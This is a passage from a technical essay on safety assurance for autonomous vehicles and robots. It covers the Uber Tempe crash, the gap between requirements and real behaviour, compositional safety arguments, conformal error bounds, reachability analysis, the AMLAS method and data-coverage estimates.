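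The delayed braking came from the requirements as well. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had the software wait one second before braking whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber intended the pause to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the collision was still avoidable after that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact.

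Removing the pause alone would not have achieved much. With the build-up of braking limited to 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car would have reached its full permitted braking only at about the moment it hit her. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

The operator's inattention is harder to classify. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel, but she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. If the system includes its operator, as it should when the operator is the main protection in an emergency, this was an operating gap, because part of the system did not do in use what the design relied on it to do. The NTSB calculated that an attentive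 driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

But the requirement was also a poor one. NTSB cites consistent research that people are very bad at monitoring automation, and get worse as it fails less often. Uber had its own evidence, having caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018, yet it seldom reviewed the videos from its cabin cameras. In autumn 2017 it also cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. Its reliance on one person's unbroken attention therefore belongs to the semantic gap, although the lapse was an operating gap. NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's own actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

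This sorting matters in practice because more training pictures would not have changed the braking rule. After the crash, Uber made its software keep an object's history when the label changed and allow for jaywalking. It also removed the one-second pause, permitted hard braking to reduce an impact, and put a second person back in the car. These changes mostly altered what the system was supposed to do. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software of September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

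### Following the design and being safe

The NTSB states that the car withheld emergency braking "in accordance with its design". The braking software could have scored perfectly on a test of whether it met its requirements.

The logic is easier to see with three sets. Let A be everything a system actually does in its operating conditions, D everything its requirements permit, and S everything that is acceptably safe. This simplifies matters, since real safety claims concern rates of harm. A system has no behaviour gap if

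A ⊆ D

which means that it does only what its requirements permit. It is safe if

A ⊆ S

A system without a behaviour gap is therefore guaranteed to be safe only if its requirements permit nothing unsafe (D ⊆ S). ISO notes that ISO 26262, the standard for faults, assumes that the intended functionality is safe, which was not the case in Tempe.

All four combinations occur:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
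| Follows its requirements | A Volvo's automatic brakes stop the car for a pedestrian in a test | Uber's software withholds hard braking, as designed |
| Departs from its requirements | A car crosses a solid line on an empty road to pass an obstacle | Uber's software fails to recognise a pedestrian |

The Volvo example comes from the same accident report. The European testing body Euro NCAP found that a Volvo with the same generation of driver assistance as the Tempe car could avoid an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 60 km/h. Uber switched this equipment off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in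 the other three.

A medical case shows how a system can follow a bad requirement without malfunctioning. Burton and colleagues examine AI Clinician, an experimental system that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. People want the patient to recover, but the software is required only to pick actions that are likely to lead to states with better scores. It uses only the patient's present state and the electronic record, so it might follow its specification exactly and still recommend more fluid for someone who a doctor can see already has too much. A doctor makes the final decision, but a busy doctor may come to accept the advice without questioning it. Testing the advice directly would also mean following it on real patients,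 a problem that a car maker can partly avoid by using a test track and dummies.

Crossing a solid line can be a harmless deviation. Burton and colleagues use the solid line to show how hard it is to specify what a human driver would do, since a car that refuses to cross it might be hit from behind. Suppose the requirements forbid crossing, but a planner that learned from human drivers crosses anyway when the oncoming lane is empty. The car has departed from its requirements but done what people wanted, so the sensible response may be to change the requirement.

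Even so, the engineers should not ignore the deviation. If they ruled out head-on collisions by assuming that the car never enters the oncoming lane, their analysis no longer applies, and the next crossing might not be on an empty road. Design reviews, proofs and simulations are evidence about the real car only as far as it matches the design. The behaviour gap is therefore worth measuring and closing, even though closing it does not make the car safe.

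In the remaining combination, a system is both unfaithful and unsafe. Examples are a car that passes a stopped school bus despite its requirement to wait, and the software that labelled a woman as a vehicle.

Matching the requirements to the developer's wishes does not guarantee safety either. Rudner and Toner call a close match between the ideal and revealed specifications necessary but not sufficient, because designers may be malicious or indifferent to harm. In driving, indifference seems the more likely problem. Pedestrians' wishes count too, but pedestrians never see the requirements, and a developer in a hurry to run more test cars may give their safety less weight than they would.

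### Robots whose task keeps changing

A robotaxi does one job, so its developers can at least try to write a single set of requirements for it. A general-purpose robot may shop in the morning and cook in the afternoon. Bahety, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) give the example of an egg in their announcement of a robotics workshop, *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots*. The robot must not break the egg in the shop but has to break it to make an omelette, so an assessor cannot judge whether a broken egg is a fault from a rule about eggs alone.

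A robot that does several tasks has a different set of designed behaviours for each, and it has to work out which task it is doing. If it is told to unpack the shopping but infers that it should cook, it might crack an egg on the counter. That would be a failure even if it met every requirement for cooking. An assessor should judge the robot by the task it was given and count the mistaken task as part of the behaviour gap. This requires a record of the instruction and of the task the robot inferred, as well as video of what it did.

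Bahety and colleagues conclude that developers cannot reduce safety to enforcing constraints "without reasoning about context, intent, and human expectations". The egg example is weak support for a claim about safety, because a broken egg is a trivial harm and mostly means the job was done badly. Their better example is a robot that slides a knife along the counter near someone's hand. The knife touches nobody, but some users would find the movement too risky and others would not mind. A fixed minimum distance that suited the nervous users might make the robot useless to someone who wants help chopping vegetables.

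Some physical limits can nevertheless stay fixed whatever the task. Bahety and colleagues say that collision avoidance and joint limits "remain important". A robot's arm should not bend past its joint limits whether it is shopping or cooking. Collision avoidance is less clear-cut, because a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them. Limits on physical quantities, such as the force a hand may apply to a person, therefore carry over between tasks better than limits on events such as contact or breakage. Unlike contextual judgement, a force limit in a separate controller still works when the robot has misunderstood its task, which is when the people nearby most need it.

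Fixed limits aren't enough, though. A force that is harmless against a forearm may injure an eye, and a gentle push is dangerous at the top of a staircase. Setting every limit for the worst case might leave the robot too weak or slow for much of its work. It makes more sense to use fixed limits as an outer boundary and add stricter requirements that depend on the task.

Developers still have to convey those inner requirements to the robot, and they can't write out a list for every kitchen. Rudner and Toner describe methods by which a robot can learn them instead, such as from human demonstrations or from people who compare pairs of its attempts and choose the better one. In another method, inverse reward design, the robot treats its stated objective as evidence of what people want rather than as a complete definition of it, which has made experimental systems more cautious in unfamiliar situations.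 Rudner and Toner found in 2021 that none of these methods could guarantee a match between what people want and what a system does. The methods also make the requirements harder to inspect. If a robot infers from a user's reactions how close a knife may come, an assessor may find no document that states the designed distance.

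## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Engineers can test a brake or a camera far more thoroughly than a whole car in traffic, so they usually build the case for a complicated machine from evidence about its parts. This reasoning, the compositional argument, has three premises:

- Each part meets its requirement.
- The requirements together imply that the system is safe.
- Each part's assumptions hold, because the other parts and the surroundings make them true.

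If all the premises are true, the system is safe. A critic therefore has to show that at least one is false, and in a driverless car any of them can be false.

### Parts that miss the target

The learned parts of a car rarely meet the requirements that safety engineers would like to set for them. The best image classifier in the National Academies committee's comparison labels 97.0 per cent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Its error rate of 3 per cent is 30 million times the rate of one in a billion that the committee gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems.

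The comparison is rough. The 97.0 per cent comes from a 2019 paper that counts a picture as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. It is a rate per picture, whereas engineers usually state targets such as 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Many labelling errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would also not make a car less safe. But a classifier with a thousandth of the errors would still miss the target by a factor of 30,000, and no practical amount of test driving could confirm that a car had met it. The committee concludes that engineers have to design systems that are safer than their learned parts.

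One of its suggestions is to add sensors, such as radar and lidar, that still work when the camera fails. Suppose each sensor misses 3 pedestrians in 100, independently of the others. Two sensors then both miss about one pedestrian in 1,100 (0.03 × 0.03), and six all miss about 7 in 10 billion, which would meet the target. But if a parked van hides one pedestrian in 10,000 from every sensor at once, the failure rate cannot fall below one in 10,000, however many sensors the engineers add.

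### Failures that come together

The same problem affects a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the system can still be trusted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one encounter in 1,000 is unlike anything in a car's training data. The driving model errs on half of these encounters and on 1 in 10,000 of the rest. The table shows the results for a million encounters with two monitors.

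| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model errors | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Errors left by a monitor that catches 99 per cent everywhere | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Errors left by a monitor that catches 99 per cent of familiar errors and half of unfamiliar ones | 1 | 250 | 251 |

The weaker monitor leaves about 250 errors in a million, some 40 times as many as the stronger one. Yet both would score 99 per cent in a test that used only familiar encounters. The correct calculation is

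P(uncaught error) = P(model errs) × P(monitor misses the error, given that the model errs)

For the weaker monitor, the second factor is 251/600, or 42 per cent. A developer who instead used the 1 per cent from the familiar test would wrongly conclude that the product is 6 in a million.

Engineers call this correlated failure, and it is likely when the monitor and the model learned from the same data. The National Academies committee warns that methods for detecting novel situations assume the training data varied in every important way that new situations might. It adds that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. If the data contained no overturned lorries, the model may not recognise one, and the monitor may not register anything unusual. A radar check for solid objects ahead is less likely to miss the lorry too, because it does not depend on the same pictures.

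In this example, further work on familiar encounters would barely help. Even if the developer eliminated every error on them, 250 of the 251 would remain with the weaker monitor.

### Leveson's objection and the reply from contracts

The system might not be safe even if every part met its requirement. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) writes that safety is "a system property, not a component property". On this view, nobody can say whether a piece of software is safe without knowing what it will control.

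Software faults that were harmless in one radiotherapy machine, the Therac-20, became deadly in a later one, the Therac-25. In the Therac-20, separate hardware blocked the beam when the software made an error. The Therac-25 reused some of that software but relied on software for the protection as well, and in the 1980s it killed patients with radiation overdoses. Similarly, in the Tempe crash, Uber's braking software met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous.

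A defender of the compositional argument can reply by writing the surroundings into each part's requirement. An assume-guarantee contract has two halves: what a part will do, and the conditions under which it will do it. An invented pair of contracts for a car travelling at 15 metres per second might read:

- The detector finds every pedestrian within 40 metres, assuming that the lens is clean and the car is travelling at no more than 15 metres per second.
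- The brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² within half a second of a command, assuming that the road is dry.

The car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes act and another 18.75 metres while braking, so it stops in about 26 metres, short of a pedestrian standing 40 metres away. On a wet road, where the brakes slow it at only 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres and hits the pedestrian. Neither part has broken its contract, because the brakes' contract doesn't cover wet roads. An engineer can see this gap in the contracts and close it by setting a lower speed limit in rain.

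Contracts can seem circular. The detector relies on the controller to keep the speed down, while the controller relies on the detector to signal when to slow. Engineers avoid this circularity by showing that the car starts in a safe state, and that if every guarantee has held up to one moment, every guarantee holds at the next.

Contracts also put a limit on the probability of an accident, even when failures are correlated. If an accident can happen only when at least one contract fails, its probability is at most the sum of the contracts' failure probabilities. Ten contracts that each fail at most once in 10 million trips give a limit of one accident in a million trips. But the sum is never smaller than its largest term, so this limit alone cannot show that a system is safer than its least reliable part. The contracts therefore have to tolerate the errors that parts commonly make. For instance,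 a planner that leaves a metre to spare can tolerate any distance estimate that is wrong by less than a metre.

In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues design systems to tolerate some component errors. Engineers have traditionally required control programs to meet every deadline, but this is increasingly hard to guarantee on complicated processors. A late command may be harmless on a straight road but dangerous during a swerve. Xu and colleagues would instead limit how far late commands and estimation errors together may move the vehicle from its ideal path. They also measure how widely the vehicle's possible states spread over a fixed period. They consider the usual stability test too weak because a stable car may leave its lane before returning to the centre.

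This answers much of Leveson's objection, but only for hazards that somebody has identified. A contract cannot protect a jaywalker if nobody has asked what the car should do about jaywalkers, so engineers still need to derive the contracts from a hazard analysis of the whole system.

### A bound on perception error

A contract for a pedestrian detector needs a limit on the detector's error, and nobody can read one off the network's design. Conformal prediction, the method behind the enlarged boxes of Dixit and colleagues' robot, obtains a limit from data instead. It ignores how the network works and needs only calibration examples for which someone knows the true answer. To bound the error in a detector's distance estimates, an engineer would:

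1. Run the detector on 99 calibration scenes and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th smallest as the bound.

If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the error in the next scene will be at most 0.8 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. To see why, add the next scene's error to the list, which makes 100. If nothing sets the new scene apart from the others, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It can exceed the bound only by ranking 96th or higher, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, with n calibration errors and a tolerated failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where

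k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The condition that nothing sets the new scene apart is called exchangeability. Formally, every ordering of the 100 errors must be equally probable. Independent scenes from the same distribution satisfy this condition. It fails if the new scene is in heavy rain and the calibration scenes were all dry, or if the scenes are successive frames of a video.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all scenes. The detector's error could exceed the bound in every foggy scene without violating the guarantee, if fog made up less than 5 per cent of scenes. Such a bound therefore offers little protection against correlated failure. It also requires more data as the permitted failure rate falls. The formula requires k to be no larger than n, so a 95 per cent bound needs at least 19 calibration errors, a bound that fails once in a million needs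 999,999, and one that fails once in a billion needs almost a billion.

### Lessons from a taxiing aircraft

Researchers developed some of these ideas on an easier task than city driving, steering an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. In early studies, researchers sorted the distances and angles into a few classes and replaced the camera and network with a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the network outputs each class for a given true class. A program could then calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway without a mathematical description of how a scene becomes an image.

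*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) added conformal prediction to this task. A small wheeled robot in a simulator replaced the aircraft, and the team collected 5,500 images from its camera. There were 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the robot could go left, right or straight on. For each image, conformal prediction produced a set of combinations that should include the true one with a chosen probability. A "shield" then permitted only actions that were acceptable for every combination in the set.

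Higher confidence made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also made the sets larger. Often no action was acceptable for every combination in a set, so the robot got stuck. At 95 per cent confidence, it completed more runs than a robot whose shield relied only on the network's best estimate. At 99 per cent and above, it completed fewer because it got stuck so often. A taxiing aircraft can stop and call for help, but a car that gets stuck on a freeway creates a new hazard.

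The study also exposed a problem with the premise that each part's assumptions hold. Scarbro and colleagues' theory starts with calibration data from an unshielded vehicle that picks its actions at random. With the shield in place, the vehicle visits different positions and its camera takes different images, so the calibration data no longer match the conditions of use. Changing the controller has therefore undermined a guarantee about the perception network, even though the network itself is unchanged. The team suggests repeatedly collecting new data with the shield in place and recalibrating, but it left this to future work and did not claim the safety guarantee it was aiming for.

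### From an error bound to every reachable state

To learn anything about collisions from a bound on perception error, an engineer must work out how the vehicle would respond to the errors. Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach from a given set of starting states and checks whether any is unsafe.

Take a car whose controller tries to halve its distance from the lane centre at each step. If the true distance is x and the perception error is v, the controller sees x + v, and the next distance is

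x − (x + v)/2 = (x − v)/2

Let η be the largest possible error. If the car starts anywhere within w metres of the centre, the next step leaves it within (w + η)/2 metres. With w = 0.4 and η = 0.2, the limits for the following steps are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225 metres, and they approach 0.2. If there are 0.6 metres of room on each side, the car stays in the lane. With η = 1, the first limit is 0.7 metres, so the analysis no longer guarantees that the car stays in the lane.

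Real vehicles follow more complicated equations, so software encloses the true set of states in a slightly larger shape at each step, and the excess builds up. If the error bound is loose, the analysis may fail to prove that a safe car is safe.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. The vehicle can leave the calculated states only after an error exceeds its bound. So if the probability that all errors stay within their bounds for a whole run is at least 95 per cent, the probability that the vehicle stays within the calculated states is also at least 95 per cent.

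A tight bound for a whole run is hard to get. Bounding each of 50 steps separately while keeping the total failure probability within 5 per cent would require 99.9 per cent confidence at every step, which makes the bounds very loose. Geng and colleagues instead treat each run as one calibration example. They also divide the possible states into regions, because perception may be much worse in some places, such as near a corner, than in others. For each region, they record the largest error in each run and apply conformal prediction to those errors. The failure probabilities allowed for the regions add up to 5 per cent.

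They tried the method on two tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, a weak car has to roll back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them, and a network estimates its position from images. In the other task, a tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using 21 lidar readings at a time. The team collected 4,000 runs for each task and kept 2,000 for testing. The table compares the method's best results, by total set size, with those of an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of location.

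| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.46 m² | 2.47 m² |
| Closest verified distance to a wall | – | – | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

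In Mountain Car, the method shrank the reachable sets by about a fifth but took five times as long. For the racing car, the improvement was small. The team trained the Mountain Car network on sharp images, then ran it on blurred ones. The guarantee still held because the calibration runs had the same blur, but it would not cover fog or a cracked lens.

Verification took more than 200 hours for a five-second run in which the racing car took one corner and its equations of motion were known. A car can leave the calculated states and still miss the wall, so the 5 per cent failure probability is not a crash rate. Still, the method cannot show that the crash rate is anywhere near one in a billion.

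### Correcting perception during a drive

Perception contracts apply the assume-guarantee idea to a learned component. For each true state of the vehicle, a contract lists the outputs that the perception system may produce. The contract must satisfy conformance, which means that the real system's output is always on the list, and correctness, which means that any output on the list leads the controller to keep the vehicle safe. Researchers have used these contracts to verify a lane-keeping system and a drone's automated landing.

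A car on the road has no access to its true state, so it cannot look up the list. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reverses the contract by using a second network to estimate, from a given output, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of them were true. For example, if a car in fog might be anywhere from 12 to 20 metres behind a lorry, the controller assumes 12.

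The team tested this in a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with learned perception it was unsafe in the 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The team deliberately chose severe weather, so these results don't estimate how often such a car would fail in normal use.

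The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73 per cent) safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average. Its success depended heavily on the controller. It made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one steering method, 12 with the second and only 6 with the third. The perception networks and the weather were the same each time, which supports Leveson's point that a component is safe or unsafe only in combination with the rest of the system.

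In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the team found that conformance had failed, meaning the true state was not always in the estimated set. Across separate test data, the set included the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The proof that the corrected car stays safe is still valid, but its main assumption, conformance, was false in nearly one test example in eleven. Any contract learned from data has this weakness, so a developer would need to measure how often conformance fails before relying on the proof.

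### Driving networks without separate parts

All these methods need a boundary between perception and control, which a network that maps pixels directly to steering does not have. Such a network has no distance estimate to bound and no separate detector to write a contract for, so the compositional argument cannot be applied inside it.

An engineer can still try to prove something about the network as a whole. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) reports an attempt to do this for four small steering networks in a simulator, two for a highway and two for a city arterial road. In each pair, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. At points along the road, the team blended a clear image and a foggy one from the same position to represent every strength of fog in between. They then used bound propagation,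 which passes the whole range of images through the network's layers, to calculate a range that must contain the steering command. They averaged the deviation from clear-weather steering along the road and compared it with the largest lasting steering error that would still leave the car in its lane.

The method's verdicts matched the simulated drives in all six test cases on the highway and in four of six on the arterial road. In the other two, the network drove safely but the method did not certify it, because the calculation allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary from point to point, while each test drive kept it constant.

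Ghalan and colleagues also report signs of failures at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, the average steering deviation was 0.69 of the permitted amount in full fog but 1.01 at 41 per cent strength. In low sun it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60 per cent. The car left its lane in both conditions, but on laps at full strength, where the calculated deviation was acceptable. Nobody drove the intermediate strengths. The laps may therefore show only that average steering deviation is an imperfect predictor of leaving the lane.

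The proofs took minutes on one graphics processor, far less time than the reachability calculations. But they covered networks of at most about 100,000 artificial neurons that controlled only the steering, at a constant 32 km/h, with one kind of disturbance at a time. The calculation also compares each network with its own steering in clear weather, so it cannot detect a network that steers badly in those conditions.

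Another option is to leave the network unchanged and check its output. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that compares each driving command with traffic-safety rules and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The guard raised task success by 15 per cent without retraining. This restores a simple form of the compositional argument, with the network as one part and the guard as the other. But the guard gets its information about the scene from the driving system, so if that system has not registered a pedestrian, the guard will not apply its rules about pedestrians and both parts will fail.

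The August 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* found that larger driving networks have few formal guarantees. Many networks described as end-to-end keep some internal structure that a separate check can use, such as a map of occupied space or a list of candidate trajectories. But training all the stages together makes it harder to trace a failure to its source. The network may also learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed and route instead of what the cameras show. Its uncertainty estimates can be badly calibrated under distribution shift, when a guard would need them most.

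The survey predicts that practical systems will let the network propose trajectories and use an assurance layer, or guard, to accept or reject them, but it leaves open where that layer should go. Checking the finished trajectory may prevent a collision without improving the reasoning that led to it, while building the check into training can improve the planner but may be harder to certify. A strict guard can leave the car unable to proceed in traffic, and a lenient one adds little protection. The survey therefore recommends reporting what triggers a guard, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and traffic violations. Two cars might have the same collision rate even though one guard intervenes every hour and the other once a year. The first car depends far more on its guard, so any hazards that guard misses matter far more.

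## What data collection and training can show

Before a driverless car carries passengers, its developer can use a labelled dataset and the trained model's scores on held-back examples to support the claim that a learned component meets its requirement. This evidence can't show how the component's errors will affect a moving car, because stored images don't change when the car brakes.

### One requirement, from hazard to road

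AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for turning such evidence into a safety argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows one hazard, a car missing a stop sign and entering a junction at speed, through all six stages.

When scoping the system, engineers first decide how many missed signs are tolerable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver. If they allow one miss in 10,000 miles and the car meets a sign every two miles (both invented figures), it may miss one sign in 5,000. They also consider the car's braking distance and the number of camera frames it gets of each sign. In the worked example, the detector must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. It may report a non-existent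 sign in less than 1 per cent of frames, and must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These per-frame limits look lax because later software combines the frames. At 15 metres per second and ten frames a second, the car records about 53 frames of the sign, so missing three scattered frames does little harm. But a branch that hides the sign may hide it in every frame. If the developer pooled the frames from all signs, a detector that missed one sign in 20 in every frame could still score 95 per cent, while missing 250 times as many signs as the invented limit allows. The 95 per cent requirement should therefore apply to each sign separately.

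**Model requirements.** The engineers next restate the requirement in terms they can test a model against. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The score must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Because good performance on one of these measures can offset bad performance on another, the developer has to show separately that a model scoring 0.90 meets the three original requirements.

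*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the method's earlier handbook, has a similar example for pedestrians. A car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the people on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the model, this becomes a rule that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. A detector that drew no boxes would satisfy this rule, so the rule also needs a limit on missed pedestrians.

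**Data requirements.** AMLAS asks for data with four properties, which the stop-sign example fills in as follows:

| Property | Requirement in the example |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's own camera and show UK road signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the entire stop sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of images |
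| Completeness | The images represent every viable combination of the listed conditions |

Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. Another condition with four levels would make 6,912. In the example, the developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Their images also come from Germany, so they remove signs that do not apply in the UK. That may not be enough, because Germans drive on the right and a network could learn to associate signs with the wrong side of the road.

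The developers train many candidate models and record the reason for each design choice. If several candidates pass the internal tests, the developers choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms.

Verification uses a separate dataset that the developers have not used. It deliberately contains a higher share of hard cases than the road does, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This helps expose weaknesses, but it also means that the model's failure rate on the dataset does not estimate its failure rate on the road. The verifiers also increase the strength of simulated fog until the model fails. In an illustrative graph, the score drops below 0.90 at a fog strength of 0.5. To use that result, someone has to work out what 0.5 means in metres of visibility.

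For deployment, the car's computer may need a lighter version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely, so engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also record the assumptions made about the model's inputs, so that monitors can check them while the system is running.

Findings at any stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues mention software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in hospitals revealed that it could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. This hazard was missing from the original hazard analysis, which was then reexamined.

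AMLAS assumes that the system's safety engineers have already identified the right requirements, so it would not by itself have corrected Uber's failure to plan for jaywalkers. A system can also have a complete AMLAS argument and still be unfit for real roads. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents such an argument for a pedestrian emergency-braking system on rural roads, with all 34 prescribed documents and other items. The developers tested the system only in a simulator and warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

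### How much of the world the data covers

Paterson and colleagues list the justification of data requirements among their open questions. Statistics offers a partial answer, because a dataset contains evidence about what is missing from it. The Good-Turing estimate, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) traces to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, is

P(next observation is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁/n

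where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why it works, remove one observation from the dataset and ask whether its kind appears among the rest. The answer is no only if it was the sole example of its kind. The share of observations for which this happens is f₁/n, and the next observation should be in much the same position.

Suppose a fleet records a million encounters with other road users, and 800 kinds of encounter appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 800/1,000,000, or one in 1,250. About 800 of the next million encounters should therefore be of kinds that were absent from the first million.

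The encounters must be separate events, sampled at random from those the car will meet in use. If the developer counted each camera frame as an encounter, an event that happened once would appear dozens of times, f₁ would fall to almost zero, and the data would seem complete.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a "kind", as these invented figures for the same million encounters show:

| What defines a kind | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next encounter is new |
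|---|---|---|
| Type of road user | 0 | About 0 |
| Type, movement, weather and light | 800 | 1 in 1,250 |
| All of these, plus clothing, exact speed and exact distance | 300,000 | 3 in 10 |

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, observed this effect in recordings from body-worn motion sensors. They sorted the same 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 kinds by activity, then into 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each refinement put a larger share of the recordings into kinds with few examples.

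When Pal and colleagues divided another sensor dataset even more finely, about 95 per cent of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. They take the match as a sign that thin coverage is a general problem, but it is weak evidence because they chose how finely to divide the sensor data. They also calculated these results from the observed share of each kind, so the results leave out kinds that never appeared.

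A sensible definition would make each kind narrow enough that the system performs about equally well on everything in it. The right definition therefore depends on the system as well as the world. For example, if a detector is less reliable at spotting people in dark coats, the definition should include clothing. Retraining may change which details matter.

Even with a good definition, the chance of meeting something new is not the chance of failing. If u is the share of encounters of unseen kinds,

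P(failure) = (1 − u) × P(failure on seen kinds) + u × P(failure on unseen kinds)

Suppose u, the share of encounters that are of unfamiliar kinds, is one in 1,250, and a car's overall limit is one failure in a million encounters. Even if the car never failed on familiar kinds, it could fail in at most one in 800 unfamiliar encounters and stay within the limit. Data collection provides an estimate of u but no direct evidence of how the car performs on the unseen kinds.

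Coverage can also be measured for a catalogue of test scenarios, and the meaning of 100 per cent then depends on what the catalogue is compared with. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from recordings of highway traffic. They found that 100 per cent coverage was possible under certain conditions, but left the completeness of the recordings to future work.

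A catalogue of scenarios cannot be used to estimate a crash rate unless it records how often each scenario occurs. Waymo's scenario library does not include these frequencies, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) states that the tests do not aim to estimate a crash rate. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that the remaining risk is unknown even after a developer has covered every scenario on its list.

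### What a good average hides

A model can have a high average score and still be dangerous, even on kinds of encounter that are in the data.

Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of them in wheelchairs. A detector that finds 99.5 per cent of the pedestrians may have missed every wheelchair user. A separate score for wheelchair users would show this, but only if the developer had thought to label them.

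The model may also rely on a cue that has nothing to do with the task. The National Academies committee describes a system that was built to tell bears from dogs and used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, the bears in them stand in snow too, and the score stays high. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing the background and checking whether the answer changes, or by using tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision.

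Learned controllers can depend just as much on the conditions they trained in. The National Academies report describes a drone trained by trial and error that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

The third problem is the training objective. A typical training algorithm minimises the average loss, which may weight a missed child and a missed traffic cone equally. Developers can use cost-sensitive learning to give dangerous errors more weight, but someone has to choose the weights.

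### Training against risk

The working definition of end-to-end safety requires tolerable risk under every mix of conditions that a claim covers. The National Academies committee, which proposed the idea, meant it as a way of training models that addresses both rare cases and unequal harms. Developers would divide the task into scenarios, state how severe the harm could be in each, specify a range of scenario frequencies, and train the model until

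Σ qₛ × pₛ × hₛ ≤ r for every q in the range

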